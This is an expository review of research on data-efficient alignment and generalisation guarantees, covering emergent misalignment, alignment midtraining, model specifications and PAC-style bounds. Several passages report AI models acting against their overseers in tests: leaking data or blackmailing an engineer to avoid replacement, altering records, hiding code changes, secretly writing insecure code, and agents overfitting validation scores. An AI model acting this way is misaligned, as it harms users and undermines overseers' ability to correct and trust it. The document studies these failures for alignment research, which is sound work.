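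Nayebi counts all the information the system needs, while the commenter counts only what the developer has to provide on purpose, so they do not disagree about the theorem. Pretraining text takes the developer far less work to provide than deliberate answers, because people wrote most of it for their own reasons and the developer needs it anyway to make the model useful. A person giving one yes-or-no answer a minute would need almost two billion years to supply 10¹⁵ bits.

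The commenter's count is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether alignment is practical. But it is useful only if the pretraining text contains the values and a short pointer can pick them out. If someone chose objectives at random after pretraining, and they were as unrelated as those in Nayebi's proof, the text would carry no information about them and the pointer would be as long as the objectives themselves. Real values are surely different, since people discuss them constantly. It is still unclear how much of what a developer wants is in the text, and how precisely a few examples can point to it.

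### The wrong persona is cheap too

A short description works equally well for behaviour nobody wants. The best-known demonstration is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user, and named the resulting spread of malice to unrelated subjects *emergent misalignment*.

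Their control experiment presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. The code alone therefore can't have caused the misalignment.

A small calculation with personas gives one possible reason. Suppose a model starts with 99.9% of its weight on a helpful assistant and 0.1% on a malicious one. The helpful assistant writes insecure code by accident in 1% of its answers, and the malicious one does so on purpose in 50%. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the malicious persona has 71% of the weight after two answers and 99% after three. If the insecure code were requested for a security course, both personas would write it equally often, and the odds would not change. Real fine-tuning doesn't update so neatly or so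 fast, but the example shows how training on insecure code can change a model's character.

There is direct evidence that something like this happens inside the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that are involved in fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data. The model has these directions before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well a model would behave on particular questions after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity on those questions beforehand.

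In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, however, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses generated from the same content did. Perhaps responses in the assistant's own voice give a model better evidence about the assistant than passages by somebody else do. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models called themselves misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but called themselves aligned. The idea that the examples switch on a single villain persona is too simple to describe the second group.

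Adding good examples may only limit misalignment to certain prompts, without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues, who diluted the bad data with other data or followed it with harmless fine-tuning. General tests no longer detected misalignment, but the models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the bad data. They had learned a conditional version of the behaviour, which takes only a few more bits to specify than the unconditional one if the condition is simple.

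Reasonable examples can also teach the wrong behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on conversations in which it did. But the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". "Always ask" fitted every example and was simpler than the intended rule. Adding conversations in which the model just answered a clear request would have ruled this out.

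### Changing what a model expects of an AI

If fine-tuning selects from what pretraining provides, a developer could also change what pretraining provides. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, which made up roughly 1% of the training data. They tested the models on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action.

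The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions for which no documents had been generated, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the ordinary text, without adding documents, lowered the rate only from 45% to 31%, so adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the rate was 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

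These documents came to more than five billion tokens, though about 500 million near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. But other models wrote them, so their bits are "cheap" in the commenter's sense. In terms of the persona example, the documents raise the weight on well-behaved AI systems before fine-tuning starts. However, they did not reliably protect the model against bad examples, as Tice and colleagues found that they did not prevent emergent misalignment.

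OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested documents from the same collection on a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. *Midtraining* continues training on documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning. One copy of the model was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. On two-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic tests, in which the model chatted with users or carried out tasks with tools, the good and bad documents led to similar behaviour on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved systems did better.

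OpenAI followed the documents with reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, and deliberately left out safety training. That may be why so little of the effect carried over. A higher starting weight on good behaviour helps most if later examples involve that behaviour, and solving maths problems doesn't draw on what a model has learned about honesty.

### Specifying behaviour in words

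The definition of teaching dimension rules out any code that the teacher and learner agree on in advance. Language is such a code, and a model learns it in pretraining. A teacher who can use English can convey "never misbehaves" in two words, instead of the 10⁵⁰⁰ labelled examples that the one-bad-prompt class requires.

Written principles can therefore convey far more information than the same number of labels. A 500-word page is roughly 650 tokens, or at most about 11,000 bits. Conveying 11,000 bits would take at least 11,000 yes-or-no labels. However, the writer and the learner have to interpret the text the same way, and the learner has to act on what it reads.

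The large developers have moved in this direction. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

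Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested how much a written specification adds to examples. In their simplest experiment, they first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining why an assistant preferred some cheeses to others. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a taste for affordable things, and the other's to a fondness for America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The examples fitted both values, and the documents determined which one each copy adopted.

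They then ran a more serious test, in which the model works as a company's email agent, finds out that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Their specification covered self-preservation, and the documents and examples reflected it, but the examples were ordinary single-turn conversations without tools.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
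|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Models first trained on the documents needed between 10 and 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a given result. The documents contained 41 million tokens, however, so the total amount of training text did not necessarily fall. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

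Li and colleagues tested whether a specification works better when it explains its rules or when it adds more of them. They expanded five rules with either reasons or detailed subrules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both versions improved on the bare rules, but reasons were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

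*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers used *honeypots*, test scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer. They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in scenarios much like the test, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they replaced the responses with ones that discussed the ethics of the situation, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

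A set of 3 million tokens did just as well. It contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice in keeping with the constitution. These conversations were much less like the test, since the assistant had no decision of its own to make. The quality of the responses mattered a lot, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better.

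Ten thousand correct demonstrations can therefore teach a model less than a much smaller set that states the reasons. A refusal to blackmail fits both "act ethically" and "don't take this particular bait", so more refusals of the same kind leave both rules in the version space.

### Knowing the rules and following them

Evidence that a few bits bring out a pretrained model's knowledge or skill doesn't establish that a few bits will make it act on the right values. A model trained on most of what people have written about ethics can predict what they value without having those values itself, and it can predict what a saint or a murderer would say equally well.

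The objection is sound, and several experiments support it. When Google DeepMind trained Gemini on documents about the traits it should have, the model could list the traits before it reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a honeypot when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about how AI systems behave. After their training on the constitution, the beliefs a model reported as Claude's still differed from those it reported as its own.

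Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to choose ships for trading runs in a fictional world. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when doing so reduces profit. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice always agreed. On new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

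Replacing 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning but still chose profit.

A good learner should respond strongly to those 164 examples, so the drop from 90% to 13% is less alarming than it sounds. The other 8,028 fit both motives, so they give no information about which one the developer wants. The documents can decide between the motives only as long as both fit the data. Once some examples contradict the charter, profit is the simpler rule that fits all of them. This sensitivity is a problem for a developer whose data contain mistakes, because a 2% error rate is easy to reach and the mistakes may all point the same way. It is also useful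 to a developer who wants to correct a model.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the documents described but the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The larger of two models followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. The smaller model followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. The effect was weaker when the documents only described the rules and contained no examples of anyone following them. Describing a rule in documents can therefore lead a model to follow it without fine-tuning examples, but in this experiment the models did so only about half the time at best.

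Later training can also undo the effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used documents to teach a model concern for animals, but the model's advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, none of them written for the blackmail test. In separate runs, the benefit of such documents did persist through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, perhaps because that training rewarded the same kind of behaviour.

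How well training on a small dataset generalises to new inputs seems to depend on what the data have in common with those inputs. Google DeepMind's chat examples were single-turn requests for advice, yet they improved Gemini's behaviour in long adversarial conversations and in tasks with tools. Training directly on honeypots reduced misbehaviour on them, but Kutasov and colleagues saw no improvement on broader audits that covered other situations. They also caution that their successes are limited to the tests they have. Anthropic has since explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and again found frontier models taking harmful actions, including altering records and hiding a change to code.

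## What do data-dependent bounds guarantee for large models?

A data-dependent bound aims to provide a mathematically guaranteed limit on a model's average error on new inputs from the same source as its training data. Honeypots and audits, by contrast, show how the model behaved on particular tests. The bound combines the model's performance on its training data with a measure of how much training changed the model. In July 2026, such a bound came within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy of a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter language model.

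### The PAC-Bayes bound

Most of these results rest on a theorem by David McAllester, which Andreas Maurer later tightened. It starts from a *prior* P, a weighting of all the candidate models that the developer fixes before seeing the data. Training on n independent examples leads to a second weighting, the *posterior* Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the theorem in roughly this form for a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

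true loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Both losses are averages over models drawn from Q. The KL divergence measures how far Q is from the prior P, and the logarithmic term grows with the confidence required. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 2 percentage points if training has not changed the weighting. It is about 7 points if the KL divergence is 100, and it reaches 100 points, which makes the bound vacuous, when the divergence is about 20,000. The theorem holds for every Q at once, so the developer may choose Q by any method after looking at the data, but must choose P beforehand.

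If Q puts all its weight on one model, the KL divergence is ln(1/P), where P is that model's prior weight. For a model with a K-bit description and prior weight 2^(−K), this is K ln 2, which leads back to the Occam bound.

Spreading Q over several models that do equally well lowers the penalty. With 1,000 equally weighted personas, the penalty for choosing one is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Spreading Q evenly over ten that fit equally well reduces it to ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The same applies to a network's weights. Suppose the prior for a weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and any value within 0.05 of the trained one works equally well. Specifying that range takes 4.3 bits, compared with 16 for an exact value.

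### From small networks to language models

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy optimised Q in this way and obtained non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, note that such results were largely limited to small models, or required adding randomness or modifying the model. A guarantee for Q applies to a network whose weights are redrawn at random for each prediction, but deployed networks use fixed weights.

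Compression avoids the randomness. If a trained network still performs well after being compressed into a short file, the file's length can serve as K. Wenda Zhou and colleagues used this idea in 2019, and Sanae Lotfi and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023, where they had to deal with two further problems.

The first was that the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues mixed the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing, so that no token's probability could fall to zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 10% share of guessing, the worst possible loss is about 13 nats.

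The second problem was that the tokens in a document depend on one another, so the theorem could count only whole documents as independent examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Even at one bit per parameter, a model would therefore take up hundreds of bits per document, and the bound becomes vacuous at about three. Lotfi and colleagues got below that limit by compressing the model more than a hundredfold. This gave the first non-vacuous bound for a large language model, but Finzi and colleagues say that compressing a model this much severely impairs it.

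In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count tokens as examples, so that one document can supply thousands. Their bound keeps the contexts in the training text fixed and limits the model's loss when each next token is drawn afresh from the true distribution. It holds even when tokens depend on one another, but it no longer covers new contexts.

### Do larger models get better guarantees?

Finzi and colleagues improved the token-level bound and applied it to *compute-optimal* models, which have the best ratio of training tokens to parameters for a fixed computing budget. That ratio is about 20 at every model size. A trillion-parameter model would train on 20 trillion tokens, so at 4 bits per parameter its description would take 0.2 bits per token. The bound for the same network was vacuous when the examples were a million labelled requests.

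For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, their bound is

loss on fresh tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

C is approximately (N/D) × b × ln 2, where b is the number of bits kept per parameter. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, √(2C) comes from the mixing with random guesses, and the quantisation gap is the loss added by rounding the weights to b bits. In the paper's rough example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per parameter, these terms add about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2. The resulting limit of about 3.8 nats is loose, but still well below the 11 nats that random guessing would give.

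They evaluated the bound at 4 bits per parameter on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. The bound improved with model size, partly because training loss fell. Σ also fell, from about 0.67 at 100 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion, according to their fitted curve. But that lowers the bound by only about 0.13 nats, and the two largest added terms, C ln V and √(2C), stay constant if b is fixed.

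The better argument for an advantage of scale is that larger models absorb less information relative to the amount of text they train on. Finzi and colleagues estimate the information absorbed from the whole training text with much the same subtraction that Donoway and colleagues use for fine-tuning. In the Pythia models, this amount grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. A compute-optimal model with 100 times as many parameters would therefore train on 100 times as much text but absorb only about ten times as much information, so C would fall tenfold.

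For the models Finzi and colleagues measured, counting parameters gave a tighter bound than using the learning curve. The two bounds are predicted to cross at about 20 to 30 billion parameters, beyond the largest Pythia model, so the learning-curve bound's advantage for frontier models is an extrapolation. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the learning curve shows that a model has absorbed little information per token but doesn't explain why.

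### A guarantee for reinforcement learning

To cover training after pretraining, Zhu and colleagues use the pretrained model as the reference point and treat each candidate as an update to its weights. An update of K bits has prior weight 2^(−K), so the pretrained model itself adds nothing to the bound. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code against unit tests.

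For a reward between 0 and 1, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true reward ≥ measured reward − (1 + 1/√n) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

Here m is the number of prompts, n is the number of answers generated for each prompt, and C is now the size of the compressed update in bits. The term 2 ln C pays for marking where the description ends. With 10,000 prompts, many answers per prompt and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit update costs

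√( (69.3 + 9.2 + 3.7) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.06

in guaranteed reward. An update 14,796 times larger costs about 7, which is vacuous. Zhu and colleagues chose neither size for this example: 14,796 is the average factor by which their method made updates more compressible.

A language model draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the update, but the proof requires a source of randomness that is the same for every candidate update. The *Gumbel-max trick* provides one. To choose each token, the procedure adds random noise from a fixed distribution to every possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The distribution is set so that a token with a probability of 70% is chosen 70% of the time. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update, and the noise can be drawn in advance, just as the prompts are.

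The next task is to make the update small. Ordinary low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains two thin matrices beside each weight matrix, but these still contain too many parameters for a useful bound on this model. *TinyLoRA*, which John Morris and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes each pretrained weight matrix only along its main directions, using a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, and trains only the coefficients of that sum. Zhu and colleagues used 16 coefficients for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in all. Anyone with the pretrained model and the random seed can rebuild everything else, so it adds nothing to C.

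So few numbers are hard to train well by trial and error, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a *teacher* with ordinary LoRA. They then used *on-policy distillation*, in which the small *student* generates its own answers and the teacher's predictions provide a training signal at every token instead of one reward at the end. The teacher can be any size because the bound depends on the final model, not on how it was found. Without distillation, the bound was 15 percentage points lower on average.

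Finally, they rounded the 3,984 numbers to five levels and compressed the result. In two of the four subject areas, over 80% of the numbers fell on a single level close to zero, so they compressed especially well. The updates take between about 430 and 1,000 bytes, similar in size to the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to raise maths scores. The penalties in this table follow from the published sizes. They include a further 2.2 points because Zhu and colleagues scored each student on 4,096 randomly chosen problems instead of the whole dataset.

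| Subject | Problems | Size of update (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Text-to-SQL means turning an English question into a database query. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy, so the bounds show that these models learned something in training that carries over to new problems. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' performance.

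This takes a lot of data. With 10,000 problems instead of several hundred thousand, updates of these sizes would take between 35 and 52 points off the guarantee. A program can easily check half a million answers, but a developer would find it much harder to have people judge whether that many answers are honest or harmful.

The theorem also strictly applies only if the problems were not in the model's pretraining text. Many come from public datasets older than Qwen3.5-4B, so some may have been in that text.

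### Other routes

When a developer changes only the prompt, the prompt fully describes the change. Madras and colleagues used a language model as the prior, so natural wording has a shorter description than gibberish. Once they had told the model what the prompt was for, "Is this hate speech?" took 17.4 nats to describe. About five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 58 nats if all tokens were equally likely. With only 150 to 300 examples, they obtained an error bound of 46.8% for this prompt, compared with a measured error of 11.2%. The bound is barely better than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question, and they say it may not be low enough to be useful.

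A longer prompt optimised for accuracy alone made fewer errors on the training examples (8.7% compared with 13.1%), but its test error was higher, at 14.1%, and it took 83 nats to encode. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that choosing a prompt that takes fewer nats to encode helps in practice.

A bound can also use simplicity in the model's internal activity. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activity in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* bases its bound on the number of ways to choose the pool of features that the data activate. For the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.6 bits per token, compared with 18.0 for random guessing.

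However, the pool contains almost all of the dictionary's features (16,001 of 16,384). The paper's formula overestimates the number of such pools, since a pool can be specified much more briefly by naming the 383 missing features. Counting them that way would lower the bound to about 9.3 bits. It would also weaken the paper's explanation, because a model that uses 98% of the dictionary across its data does not generalise by using few features overall.

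Leroux and colleagues survey bounds that cover only the weights that training visits. The penalty in these bounds has two parts. The first depends on the shape of the path through those weights, and the second on how strongly the data influence that path. Long excursions raise the first part, while weights that cluster together add little to it. The second part is essentially impossible to calculate for the optimisers that developers use.

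In 2026, Mario Tuci and colleagues replaced it with a stability assumption, namely that swapping one training example changes the loss by at most a small amount β, even for models picked out along the path. For losses between 0 and 1, one version of their penalty is at least 4 × β^(1/3), which is 4 percentage points if β is one in a million and 40 if β is one in a thousand. The bound could therefore be useful for a very stable training method, but someone would first have to show that the method is that stable.

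### Which model does the certificate cover?

Zhu and colleagues certify the compressed student, and Finzi and colleagues certify a model with rounded weights and some random guessing mixed in. Than and Phan correctly object that a guarantee for an altered model need not carry over to the original. A developer could deploy the certified student, but would lose the teacher's extra accuracy.

Than and Phan offer a bound for unmodified networks. It divides the input space into regions and adds a penalty that depends on how the training data fall into them. For a large image classifier with an error of 20%, they report a certificate of 30%. But the theorem cannot hold as stated, because it allows the model to depend on the training data in any way, and the penalty in the version they compute does not depend on the model. A lookup table that stored every training answer and got everything else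 wrong would have no training error, so on the same data its certificate would be 30% or lower, even though its true error would be close to 100%.

Bazinet and colleagues have a sounder way to cover an unmodified model. They train a simple *surrogate* that has a good bound of its own, then measure how often it disagrees with the target model on fresh inputs. The target can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

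error of target ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement.

The fresh inputs need no labels, so they are easy to collect. On CIFAR10, one of these surrogates gave an error bound of 35% for a network whose test error was 5.8%. An older bound based on the size of the network's weights was 3.8 × 10²¹%.

The method works less well the more the target outperforms its surrogate. This surrogate had a test error of 15%, so it must disagree with the target on at least 9% of images, and the sum cannot fall much below 24%. Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that a good surrogate for a very complex model may be hard to find. They tested the method on classification, including sentiment classification with GPT-2, and left text generation to future work.

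### What does it add to a test?

The tightest of their CIFAR10 bounds, 17.4%, used a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Since that score is an ordinary test result, the surrogate's complexity does not affect the bound. *Sparse Semantic Dimension* also acknowledges that an ordinary test of the frozen model would give a tighter guarantee. With the paper's 70,000 sequences, the penalty for such a test would be less than 0.1 bits.

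The same is true of the reinforcement-learning result. Each training stage ran for 200 steps of 64 problems, so the teacher and the student together could have learned from at most 25,600 of the 456,285 maths problems. A second theorem by Zhu and colleagues applies to problems that had no influence on the model, and its bound does not depend on the size of the update. With 4,096 such problems and 64 answers to each, the penalty would be about 2.4 points instead of 10.9.

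A compression bound still has some advantages. It remains valid on problems the developer used for training, which helps when there are none to set aside for a test, and it covers every possible update at once. Its defenders mostly argue that it explains something a test does not. *Sparse Semantic Dimension* describes its certificate as structural because it relates the model's performance to the features the model uses. The paper adds that those features can reveal unfamiliar inputs. On random tokens, the term for features outside the usual pool rose from 0.12 to 1.67 bits.

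The small updates explain part of what happened in fine-tuning, which must mostly have brought out ability the pretrained model already had. But the bound doesn't explain why pretraining produced a model that needed such small updates. The teacher performs better than the student but has no useful bound, so a short description cannot be the whole explanation of why models generalise. Gastpar and colleagues' results also give no reason to expect one formula to be tight for both the teacher and the student.

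Like any PAC guarantee, even a tight certificate bounds only the average loss. Also, a model that learned to pass the unit tests with broken programs would get as good a certificate as one whose programs work.

The main theorem also applies only to the training distribution. Zhu and colleagues reply that a developer with checkable problems from another area can use the second theorem there. They tested all twelve ways of moving a student from one of their four subjects to another. The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's measured accuracy in nine of them, by as much as 25.9 points when moving from mathematics to general knowledge. From Text-to-SQL to mathematics, it was 4 points lower. The theory does not cover environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools. Zhu and colleagues also do not know whether much larger models could keep their performance with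 updates this small.

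## Can a finished model be checked regardless of the size of its behaviour space?

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and will not change it again. The developer then tests it on m fresh inputs, drawn at random from some distribution. If the model fails on more than a fraction ε of the inputs in that distribution, the chance that it passes all m tests is below e^(−εm), as in the proof of the finite-class bound. Setting this to be at most δ gives

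m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

Checking a model against a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 300 tests. The number is the same for a model with ten parameters as for one with a trillion, although the finite-class bound required a quadrillion examples for the larger model.

The formula is the finite-class bound without the term ln|H|, which covered every behaviour the learner might have returned. The term drops out because there is only one behaviour to check here. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states that the model must be independent of the test data for the bound to apply.

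If the model fails some of the tests, the developer can still estimate its failure rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 tests give an estimate within one percentage point of the true rate with 95% confidence, whatever the model's size. These results concern average behaviour, and some failure rates are too small to test directly.

### When the tests help to choose the model

A learner searches for a behaviour that fits its examples, so if some bad behaviour fits them by luck, the learner may well find it. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a developer uses tests to choose a model. Suppose 1,000 models each fail on 1% of inputs. Each has about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests, so about 49 of them pass. If the developer releases one of the 49, it will still fail on 1% of inputs despite its perfect test record.

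Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on pure noise. They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and labels chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both the training set and a separate test set of 10,000 examples, then built a classifier that took a majority vote of 500 of them. It scored over 63% on the test set because the analyst had used that set to select the attributes, so the vote combined 500 tiny accidental correlations.

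Reusing the test data weakens the guarantee more when the test results could have led the developer to more different models. The finite-class formula applies again, with the number of these possible models in place of |H|.

| What the tests have told the developer | Possible models | Tests needed for 1% failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing before the final test | 1 | 300 |
| Only that earlier attempts failed, for up to 50 attempts | 50 | about 690 |
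| The answers to 50 yes-or-no questions | up to 2⁵⁰ | about 3,800 |
| Enough to select any setting of a trillion 16-bit parameters | up to 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) | about 10¹⁵ |

The second row requires few extra tests because a developer who stops at the first pass has seen only failures before it, so each attempt can produce only one possible model. Most developers, though, would naturally respond to a failure by looking at which tests went wrong. The results of m individual tests contain m bits of information, and with that many bits the formula cannot guarantee a failure rate below 69%, however large m is. A developer who has seen these results could make the model pass by storing the right answer to every failed test.

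*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this kind of counting to AI agents that do machine-learning research. In one experiment, an agent could submit up to 50 models and learned only whether each beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound on the gap between measured and true loss is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh record-breaker, which about 14 million different feedback histories could have produced.

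Bertran and colleagues also found that ordinary research depends on less information about the validation set than its long history of scores suggests. A fresh agent could largely reproduce a result from a 32-token summary of the method. But when they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

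Tracking several criteria at once makes reusing a test set riskier. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the necessary test set grows only like log k, where k is the number of submissions, if the number of criteria is fixed, but has to grow like √k once the number of criteria itself grows like log k. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that switched at random between two models, then combining the ones that did well. When the feedback showed results for each task, the final system came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 88% to 100% of trials. A developer who tracks honesty, privacy and refusals separately gets this richer kind of feedback, but nobody knows how often normal development runs into the problem.

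### Testing against a population of requirements

Even an untouched test set gives only the average of one loss over inputs from one source, and that average can hide the failures that matter most. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving models trained to imitate human drivers. One predicts routine steering on wide roads slightly better, while the other is much safer around rare hazards. The first model can have the better average loss because the hazards are so rare.

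Their *Aligned-PAC learning* framework, published in October 2026, replaces the single average with many requirements, which they call proxies. Each requirement has its own loss function, input distribution and threshold (the highest acceptable average loss). One requirement might limit collisions in hazardous situations, and another might limit imitation error on ordinary roads. Doing better than necessary on the second cannot make up for missing the first.

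The requirements come from a population T. The developer trains the model on a sample of them and hopes that it will also meet the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua thus treat alignment as a generalisation problem, in which requirements take the place of the examples in ordinary PAC learning.

Write r_t(h) for the average loss of model h on requirement t, and τ_t for the threshold. With losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, the risk of h on a collection Q of requirements is

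R(h; Q) = average over t in Q of (max{r_t(h) − τ_t, 0})².

A requirement that the model meets adds nothing, and larger violations count disproportionately. The *misalignment gap* is the risk on the whole population minus the risk on the training requirements:

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_train).

If a model meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.2 on a tenth of the population, the gap is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small, because a model that misses every requirement by the same amount has a gap of zero.

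### How much testing does the gap take?

For a model fixed in advance, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that on the order of

ε^(−2) log(1/δ)

fresh requirements, and the same order of examples in total, are enough to estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The class of models does not appear in the formula.

They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Suppose the population contains two kinds of requirement, one that the model meets perfectly and one that it fails completely, and only the first kind turned up in training. The gap is then the share of the second kind. Deciding whether that share is 50% or slightly more is like detecting a small bias in a coin, which takes a number of tosses that grows as 1/ε². This holds even if the model's exact score on each sampled requirement is known.

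Testing each sampled requirement on a few examples and averaging the squared violations overstates the risk. If a model's true loss equals the threshold, its true violation is zero, but an unlucky sample shows a violation and a lucky one counts as zero, so the errors don't cancel. Keeping this bias small takes about 1/ε examples per requirement, and the total then grows as 1/ε³. The paper's method reaches the rate above by making most of its assessments with very few examples and using a small number of larger ones to correct the bias.

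The constants are large, however. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the simple method takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. With the constants in its proof, the better method takes about 440 million examples, and it needs fewer than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015. An accuracy of 0.01 is also coarser than it sounds, since a model that missed every requirement by 10 percentage points would have a risk of 0.01.

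### A test that a developer could run

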